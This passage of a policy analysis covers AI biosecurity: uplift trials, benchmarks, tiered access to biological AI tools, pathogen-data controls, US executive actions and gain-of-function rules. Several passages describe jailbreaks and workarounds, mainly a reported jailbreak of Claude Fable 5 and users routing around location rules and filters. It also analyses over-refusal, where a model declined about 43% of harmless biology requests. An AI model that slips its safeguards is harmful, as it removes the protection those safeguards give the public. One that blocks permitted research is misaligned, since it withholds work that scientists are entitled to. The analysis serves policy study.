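A higher score is also hard to interpret. Anthropic said that in an earlier round of these trials, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. If a plan has six fatal mistakes and a model helps someone fix four, the score will rise, but the plan will still fail. A further small improvement might then make it work. Plan scores could therefore overstate the danger for several generations of models and then understate it.

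In 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In one comparison, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, while those with only the internet averaged 0.37. But *CB Threat Models* reports that in the catastrophic scenario trial, graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that a person could credibly carry out.

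Trials with trained biologists address a risk that the beginner studies miss. Skilled people can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may benefit from a model that would mislead a beginner. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its older models, including Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous research, but that this was no longer true of its newer models. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured this kind of help, which would be harder to study because trained biologists are expensive to recruit and vary widely in what they already know.

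OpenAI has started to test for research ability more directly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory tests from the company's November report on its newest models:

- In Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model cannot have read them.
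- EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and scores accuracy and novelty separately.
- The research group Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms.

These abilities would be just as useful for developing medicines, and none of the tests shows which use would benefit more. Bio-Probe also has only 21 results, so each one counts for nearly 5% of the total.

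### What benchmark scores add

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing models. Unlike a trial, it needs no human participants, so evaluators can run it on every new model and see how fast models are improving.

SecureBio combines several biology benchmarks into a single Bio Capabilities Index, covering skills from solving laboratory problems to writing code that runs laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that the index has risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same company because they refuse more of the questions. A low score can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that its safeguards are working. These two cases call for different responses if someone might remove the safeguards or steal the model.

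The index is useful for seeing a trend, but a ten-point rise can't be translated into how many more people could complete a dangerous project. A combined score can also hide the skill that matters. A model might improve at nine easy stages of a project while remaining useless at the tenth, and the index would still go up.

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which Ackerman and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to link questions to the stages of an attack. They divided the threat from bacteria into categories and tasks, both technical and operational (such as planning), and considered attackers of different ability. They collected more than 7,000 candidate questions and kept 1,010, partly by asking whether a good answer would give someone real help beyond existing sources. Human experts judge the model's answers. Evaluators can use the benchmark to see where a model helps most, which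 a single index can't show. But it covers only bacteria, and the judgment that an answer would help is made without watching anyone try to use it.

Other recent benchmarks show that a model can have biological knowledge and still fail to produce usable plans. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete projects for assembling DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that required a full protocol. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of 50 at least once. Its failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, but contained mistakes that only an experienced person would notice. Repeated attempts could therefore help an expert, who could pick out the good plan, more than a beginner, who might spend months on a bad one.

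*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a related pattern, in which models were fairly good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but weaker on tasks that depended on knowing which approach an expert would consider best or most likely, as troubleshooting often does. This is hard to reconcile with the high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which also covers troubleshooting. Question format probably explains part of the difference, since recognizing true statements in a list is easier than proposing a solution.

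Safeguards need their own benchmarks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 requests in three groups, from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics, used to measure whether a model answers and refuses the right ones. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly because the same model can respond differently on different days. In early November 2026, the share of harmless requests that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A release-day result may therefore be wrong a few weeks later, even if the model's name has not changed.

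### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the help each test gives participants, since a test that gives more help shows less about what they could do without it. A written question states the problem clearly. A computer task may include the key paper, as the long virology task did. The laboratory trial supplied equipment and materials, but participants had to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

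The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers to separate questions, so AI's help on one question still counted if it failed on the next. In the laboratory, one wrong piece of DNA ruined every later step. A model that is right 80% of the time would score well on a written test, but a person who relied on it for ten decisions in a row would get all ten right only about 11% of the time, if the errors were independent and nobody caught them. People do catch some errors, especially when an experiment visibly fails and they can try again, and experts catch more than beginners.

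The laboratory participants got the most help with growing cells, which is physical work, and had great difficulty choosing DNA on a computer. This evidence poorly fits the explanation that AI helps with thinking but not with physical work. Models could readily give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but choosing DNA required exact analysis of long sequences, at which the models of mid-2025 were unreliable. Newer models are better at this analysis, so the largest gap between written and physical results may shrink without beginners gaining any manual skill.

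Some of the difference may also be due to chance. The laboratory result's range of uncertainty is wide enough to include a moderate benefit, which would be compatible with a large benefit on written questions.

### Which tests could support a legal threshold

A legal threshold has to give the same result no matter who applies it and measure something close enough to harm to justify restricting a product. Benchmarks are the most consistent, while laboratory trials come closest to measuring harm.

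If a law relied on the second kind of evidence alone, the result could depend entirely on which side had the burden of proof. Suppose Congress restricted any model that doubled a beginner's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 is below that limit, but its interval extends above it. The trial would therefore not be enough for a developer to prove that its models were below the limit, or for an agency to prove that they were above it.

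A larger trial would narrow the interval. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. If costs rose in proportion, a trial with 250 people in each group would cost about $6 million, which frontier developers could easily afford. Time is the greater obstacle, because the trial took four people more than a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the participants were still in the laboratory. An agency with 30 or 60 days to review a release could not wait for such a trial.

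Written plans are faster to produce and grade, but a threshold based on them would depend on the graders and the list of steps they used. If each company chose its own graders and list, the results would not be comparable. Written plans could still help an agency decide whether a model needs closer study, particularly if independent graders looked for fatal mistakes instead of adding up points.

The most workable arrangement would use benchmarks to decide which models need further review, and laboratory trials every year or two to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. SecureBio wants evaluators to run standard tests with the same settings, so that scores are comparable across models. A law would need to specify those settings, including whether safeguards are on, how many attempts a model gets, and how refusals count. It would also need to keep the questions private. Some participants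 in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks online, and a model could learn the answers in training.

Laboratory trials would also be more informative if they measured progress through each step as well as final success, as Hong and colleagues recommend. Far more people complete a first step than a whole sequence, so measuring each step lets a trial of the same size detect smaller effects. However, a first step is further from harm, and officials would have to decide how much progress by how many people should count as dangerous.

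## 2025 to 2026: tiered access and the cost of restricting research

Even with a reliable test of what a model can do, someone would still have to decide who may use it. Under tiered access, that decision can differ between users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available. Mythos, whose safeguards Anthropic designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through trusted access programs.

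Biologists are used to tiered access. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold3 online but gives the model's weights only to people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation.

### Four risk levels for biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello (2026) build on these practices in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

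Under the framework, a developer decides how risky its tool is and what kind of access to offer. A user with the full model (its code, training data and weights) can train it further, remove its built-in safeguards and pass it on without anyone knowing. A user with access through an application programming interface (API) only sends requests to the host's servers, so the host can watch for unusual requests and follow up with the user. The framework therefore allows lighter checks for API users.

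| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
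| 4 (high) | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Each level adds checks to those of the previous one. The host first establishes that a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and looking for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At the next level, users must also have a reason for access, so they have to prove their identity more firmly, for instance in a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community. If access is for a specific project, the host also looks at documents such as a grant and may contact someone else at the institution.

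Doctors use adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, but many patients are already immune to the natural virus. The gene-therapy model designs variants that can escape this immunity, which could make treatment possible for more people. The same ability would be alarming in a model of dangerous viruses. Carter and Butchello put the gene-therapy model at level 3 partly because it is unlikely to work for other viruses.

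A doctoral student at a small university would need little more than a working university email address to use the model through the API. To download it, she would also have to prove her identity and show a link to the scientific community, such as a publication or, failing that, a reasonable explanation. The license would forbid her to share the model.

Developers assign the risk level themselves. They start from a list of possible misuses for each of eight types of tool, then consider three factors that could raise the level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. A proper assessment would also consider who might misuse the tool and what else they would need, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise and money for that.

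Developers who assess their own tools could underrate them. The framework also counts experimental proof that a model's designs work as a reason for a higher level. Such proof is a sensible guide to risk, but a developer could keep its tool at a lower level by not running the experiment, which would not make the model any safer.

The upper levels also need staff to check identities and read project plans year after year. A company can pay for this more easily than a university group whose members leave every few years. Carter and Butchello therefore want shared platforms to do the checking and funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly.

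### Five levels for training data

Access controls can also start with the training data. Some developers already leave out data on dangerous viruses, but Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins told Axios that these developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data matters and have to guess (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for pathogen data. They argue that data is a good point of control because collecting it takes money and laboratory expertise, while computing power and code are increasingly easy to get. They also report that Evo 2, whose developers had excluded human viruses from its training data, became better at predicting the sequences of these viruses when it was trained further on them.

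| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or avoid detection | Accredited identity |
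| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use; a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance; a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and they can take out only results that have been checked. OpenSAFELY, a system in England, already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar scientists from removing the weights of any model they trained there, so that nobody could publish the model.

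For the gene-therapy model, newly collected genome sequences of adeno-associated viruses would belong in BDL-1 because these viruses infect people. The laboratory would need managed access to use them but wouldn't need approval for a particular project.

The answer is less clear if the laboratory adds measurements of which variants escape immunity. Scientists generally consider these viruses harmless, but BDL-3 refers to virus families, and this one includes parvovirus B19, which causes a common childhood rash. A literal reading of the definition could put data from ordinary gene-therapy research under the second-strictest controls. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary and want the final rules to specify the virus families, types of data and quantities that each level covers.

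Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write those rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would cover privately funded work too.

The proposal covers only new data, since nobody can withdraw the viral genomes that are already public. This is a serious limit if a model can learn the most dangerous skills from public sequences alone. The higher levels are based on the assumption that a model also needs measurements of what a virus does. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models could learn enough this way.

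They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Fast sharing helps vaccine developers when they need the data most. But it would also make public new data on a pathogen that is already spreading, and officials could not restrict that data again once the outbreak ended.

### What the companies' programs offer

The companies run their own access programs, mostly for models they host. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organization's behalf. Their research purpose also has to fit the organization's mission. These checks are similar to the ones NTI suggests for API access to a level 4 tool.

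OpenAI added a program for defenders, Rosalind Biodefense, in May 2026. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, OpenAI sponsors access to its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, for outside developers who build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It also opened the model to selected US government agencies and allied partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes what some of the early participants want to do with it:

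- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, is testing the model as a way to assess suspicious sequences, including new designs.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether AI can help its scientists choose better candidates for drugs and vaccines.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model in a system that screens altered enzymes for treatments and for studying new threats.
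- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is using it in its effort to develop vaccines within 100 days of a new threat, including for the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

These plans date from launch day, so they show who got access and why, but not whether any vaccine or screening tool arrived sooner as a result.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains that the company's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, which leaves researchers in biology and chemistry with the less capable Opus models. Anthropic is setting up a program with the US government to give life-science professionals access to Mythos models, and has enrolled its first participants.

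### Measuring what restrictions cost

AI may do a great deal for biology, but most of that is irrelevant to the question of where to put a restriction. If a filter never interferes with a cancer laboratory's work, the laboratory's progress is no argument against the filter. The cost of a restriction is the benefit that people lose because of it, through delay, refusal or exclusion. As with marginal risk, the result depends on what they could use instead:

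benefit lost = legitimate users affected × time affected × advantage over the next-best option per unit of time

The last term can be much smaller than the full value of the model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Claude Fable 5 redirects questions on subjects such as virology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. A virologist therefore loses only the difference in usefulness between the two models, which may be slight for summarizing papers but large for a difficult design problem.

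Consider an invented program for a tool that saves a researcher four hours a week compared with the next-best option. A thousand legitimate researchers could use it. Of these, 200 never apply because they expect to fail the checks, 40 apply and are wrongly rejected, and 760 get in after waiting three weeks. Over a year, the losses are:

- delay: 760 × 3 weeks × 4 hours = 9,120 hours;
- wrongful rejection: 40 × 52 weeks × 4 hours = 8,320 hours;
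- not applying: 200 × 52 weeks × 4 hours = 41,600 hours.

The total loss is 59,040 hours, or 28% of what the tool could have saved. Most of it falls on people who never applied and so would not appear in the program's records. Hours are also a crude measure, since an hour saved on a vaccine during an outbreak is worth far more than an hour saved on formatting references.

Real figures exist for only some of these terms. The best evidence on wrongful refusals comes from SecureBio's BioTIER test, in which one Anthropic model failed to answer about 43% of harmless biology requests even after it improved in November 2026. The test's requests are not a random sample of what biologists ask, so a working biologist wouldn't necessarily lose 43% of the model's help. The harm from a refusal also varies, from ten minutes spent consulting a textbook to possibly years of lost work if a laboratory gives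 up on a project.

The companies acknowledge the problem but do not quantify it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 with expert advice, then retrained the filter. The Next Web reports that the filter still blocks some low-risk questions as a safety margin and that Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

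The National Institutes of Health has an older system for controlling access, in which committees decide who can see individual human genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, these committees can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Even a two-week check would use up 14% of CEPI's 100-day target, so it makes sense to approve defenders before an outbreak starts.

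Evidence on research speed is weaker still. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory run by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40%. Buntz calls this OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result so far, but points out that it measures the whole system, which included robots, access to scientific papers and people preparing samples. The result also doesn't show how much a restriction would hinder research, which would require comparing the same laboratory with and without the restricted capability.

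Companies could make that comparison fairly cheaply. If a program had more qualified applicants than it could take at once, the company could admit them in random order and compare the work of those admitted early with that of those still waiting. The results would cover only people who had applied, and differences in time saved or experiments completed would show up long before any effect on medicines. The results would still be much better than the current evidence, which is mostly the companies' own descriptions.

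### Who is left out

Legitimacy checks tend to favor people at rich, established institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about researchers at newer or poorer organizations, particularly in the Global South, who may be just as competent but have fewer publications and belong to institutions a reviewer has never heard of. One wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge these cases, which would be fairer to unusual applicants but slower for everyone.

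OpenAI's special access program is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, which probably excludes many small laboratories. Its Rosalind Biodefense program, however, accepts qualified applicants from anywhere in the world and pays for their access.

Tiered access can also reach people whom an open release would leave out. Running a downloaded model takes computing power and technical skill. An API with a simple interface requires much less of both, so a small laboratory might get more from a supervised service than from free model weights. This argument is a large part of Carter and Butchello's case for APIs, but it holds only if the service is cheap and the host approves the laboratory.

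Some researchers are excluded deliberately. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that the United States must therefore deny their researchers access to the most capable models. A rule based on nationality or location is easy to state, but it excludes a country's cancer researchers as well as its weapons scientists.

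### The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how hard it is to sort users by what they ask. It describes five cases in which Claude was used for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists or services that gave scientists access, and Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended harm. All five cases involved people getting around Anthropic's restrictions on customer location.

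Anthropic's filter worked as intended in two of the cases, which involved gain-of-function research on viruses. In one, it blocked requests for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. In the other, it restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given limited help with planning and data analysis.

The remaining cases were harder to judge. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a full grant application for a study of how certain viruses disable the immune system. The filter allowed this because the proposed experiment would have weakened the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. The last two cases involved research on toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. The filter allowed most of this work because Anthropic had designed it to keep beginners away from known weapons. Anthropic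 closed the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, not because it had found the research harmful.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. If these users are typical, a ban on such institutions would mainly stop harmless work. Weber might accept that loss, but a risk-benefit analysis should include it.

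Anthropic concludes that filters can't allow the benefits while preventing the harms, because filters can't reliably detect a user's intent. It therefore wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, filter the highest-risk content, and store records so it can look for misuse.

The cases support the first part of this argument better than the second. At least one of the scientists worked at what Anthropic considered a credible institution, and others were applying for grants. NTI's strictest checks involve funding documents and institutional support, which some of these scientists could probably have supplied. Such checks are good at exposing people who pose as scientists, but identifying a dangerous project by a real scientist requires reviewing the research itself, as federal funders have tried to do for risky laboratory work since 2017.

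Even asking scientists about their purpose might not be enough. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet program that employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have answered questions about their intentions truthfully.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own users. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with details of the research, to avoid exposing people to harm. This also makes its judgments hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic does not claim that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

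### What tiers cannot control

Tiered access at one company does little if users can go to another. In the gain-of-function case involving a grant application, the service that gave scientists access to Claude began sending sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. A national access standard could close such gaps between US companies, but it would not cover foreign developers or models people have already downloaded.

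Tiered access does most of its good and most of its harm before an open-weight model matches the restricted one in biology. After that, a determined attacker can use the open model without applying for access. Legitimate researchers can use it too, so the restriction also hinders less research. General benchmarks give only a rough idea of how long an open model will take to catch up, because a model can match another at writing code and still be worse at troubleshooting experiments.

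Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, may shorten the period. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which has released many of its models with open weights. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the answers concern biology, and the model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges does not show how much biological skill their models gained.

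Tiered access can no longer restrict many biological AI tools. Evo 2, for instance, resembles NTI's example for level 2, which would limit the full model to identifiable users, but its weights are already public. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments. If so, nobody has decided which tier those models belong in.

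Controlling new data might achieve more than controlling access to these tools. An open model not trained on the most sensitive data is less dangerous if that data is hard to obtain. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that securing the data could therefore make it easier to release models openly, which would reduce the burden on research.

AI agents complicate any system that assigns a tier to each tool separately. An agent is a model that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out, so it could operate a biological tool for someone who lacks the skill. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) note that scientists are already making rapid progress in combining biological models with general-purpose models and agents. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety group, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*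 (2026) that the combination may have capabilities that evaluators would miss by testing either part alone.

A tool might belong at level 2 when only specialists can use it and at a higher level when an agent can run it for anyone. The developer of the tool may not know which agents will use it, and the developer of the agent can't test it with every tool on the internet. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought an API with basic identity checks could make it harder for agents to reach a tool unnoticed. For a tool that people can download, the only remaining control is on the agent, and that control would not hold for an open-weight agent.

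## 2025 to 2026: federal reviews, an emergency restriction and new biology rules

The companies designed these access programs largely without federal rules. In July 2025, the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which described the role the administration wanted for the government. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the plan a sweeping roadmap for winning the "AI race". Most of it aims to speed up development, and it encourages companies to release open-weight models. But the plan also warns that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes.

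The plan made CAISI responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that understand biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It did not require companies to submit models or specify evaluation results that would lead to a restriction. A separate part of the plan covered benefits and suggested sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to provide training data for biological models. The plan did not assign anyone to weigh these benefits against the risks.

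### The executive order of June 2026

The administration moved toward reviewing models before release because of cybersecurity rather than biology. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials then argued for months about how to respond. President Trump called off the signing of one version of an executive order because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with each new model. The final version cut this to 30 days, which was the most significant change according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

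Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model exceeds the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
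3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Mondaq points out that the order provides no criteria for choosing them.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Officials may therefore see a model before its developer has finished the safeguards for the public version, which makes residual risk hard to judge.

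The order never mentions biology. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, and the Department of Health and Human Services has no named role. The Commerce Department only advises, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI, which the Action Plan had put in charge of evaluations less than a year earlier. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, and neither would a biological AI tool such as Evo 2.

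Biology might still come into the reviews indirectly. The models that are best at hacking are often among the best at biology too, and the order does not prevent officials from running biological tests on a model once they have access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that classification may let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Officials could therefore have already added biology, or decided against it, without outsiders knowing.

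On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the Trump administration's AI framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

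There are good reasons to keep the test questions and detailed findings secret, but the government could publish which risks are under review, what the deadlines are and who makes the decision without revealing any tests.

Mondaq also doubts that the process will be entirely voluntary in practice, because companies that stay out risk more scrutiny from national security officials. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic learned how much the government could do without a licensing system.

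### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreign nationals living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning both models off for every customer, and did so that night. Its other models stayed available.

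The directive's legal basis was export control, which is meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, which is probably why the directive covered people in Anthropic's offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The June 2 order did not prevent the directive, because its ban on mandatory approval limits only what officials can do under that part of the order.

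According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, the Commerce Department reportedly acted after Amazon gave the administration a report about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. RANE reports that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 and that the White House was worried about China using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) instead describes a jailbreak of Fable 5. The two accounts may describe the same jailbreak if Fable 5 and Mythos 5, like their successors, were one model with different safeguards.

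Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

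This argument about marginal risk holds only if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic believed. Even a harmless demonstration can be a warning that someone will soon find a broader method, particularly for a model much more capable than its rivals. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards broadly, although outside testers had not found one in thousands of hours of attempts before the launch. The government has not published its own assessment, so the public information comes mostly from Anthropic, which has a great deal of revenue at stake.

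Anthropic also argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a process set by law that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

Access returned on July 1, after about 18 days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on the platforms it controls, such as its API and its programming tool Claude Code. Mythos 5 also returned.

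The Commerce Department had acted without a published threshold for jailbreaks, so Anthropic could not show that it was below one. The department also had few good remedies. Export controls restrict access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone plans to misuse a model, and in practice the rule cut off Americans too. With a prepared procedure, the department could have taken narrower steps, such as restricting the affected function while experts examined the jailbreak, and specified in advance what Anthropic had to prove to restore access to its models.

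The strongest argument for the government's action is that it responded to a possible danger within hours. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for a 30-day review would have been a mistake. A federal framework would need an emergency power like this, probably one that expires quickly and requires the government to give the company the evidence.

A biological case would be harder. Anthropic could quickly check whether other models found the same software flaws, because a flaw is either present or absent. Nobody could check biological advice as quickly, given how much the uplift studies disagree. A mistake could also do more harm. A ban on foreign nationals would cut off many scientists in American laboratories, and 18 days is nearly a fifth of CEPI's 100-day target for a vaccine.

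### The July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research

The administration's rules for laboratory biology are much more detailed than anything it has published about AI models. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaced the 2024 policy, following an executive order from May 2025. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the new policy's release date as July 28.

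The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve, or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Many ordinary experiments could meet the first condition, so the second is the main test for separating them from dangerous ones.

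Research that only *could* produce one of these outcomes is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can fund it after a review:

1. The scientist and a committee at the scientist's institution make an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying for money.
2. If an agency is considering the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
3. A single independent body for the whole government reviews both, normally within 90 days, and recommends whether to fund the project.

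The review body can complete a review in 30 days or less in a public health emergency or for work critical to national security, if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. It must also report its recommendations to the public every year. That would be an improvement on the old HHS system, which left almost no public record of how reviewers weighed risks and benefits.

Benefits have a smaller role than the paperwork suggests. Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers are to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and drugs against the possible harm. But the independent body's main job is to make sure that a project is not in the banned category, and the risk-reduction plan must ensure that no banned research takes place. A scientist cannot get a dangerous experiment approved by showing that it would be very useful, unless the benefit persuades reviewers that the experiment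 doesn't meet the definition.

Whether research is banned or reviewed therefore depends largely on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome or only "could potentially" have one. The policy explains "could potentially" as a likelihood that experts would consider "non-trivial", but puts no number on either standard. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Others object to the ban itself. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

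An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also look for dangerous research funded by other sources and report it each year. Companies and private laboratories with no federal funding are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow similar procedures.

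For AI, the important distinction is between designing an agent and making one, because the policy prohibits purely computational work only if an entity of concern takes part.

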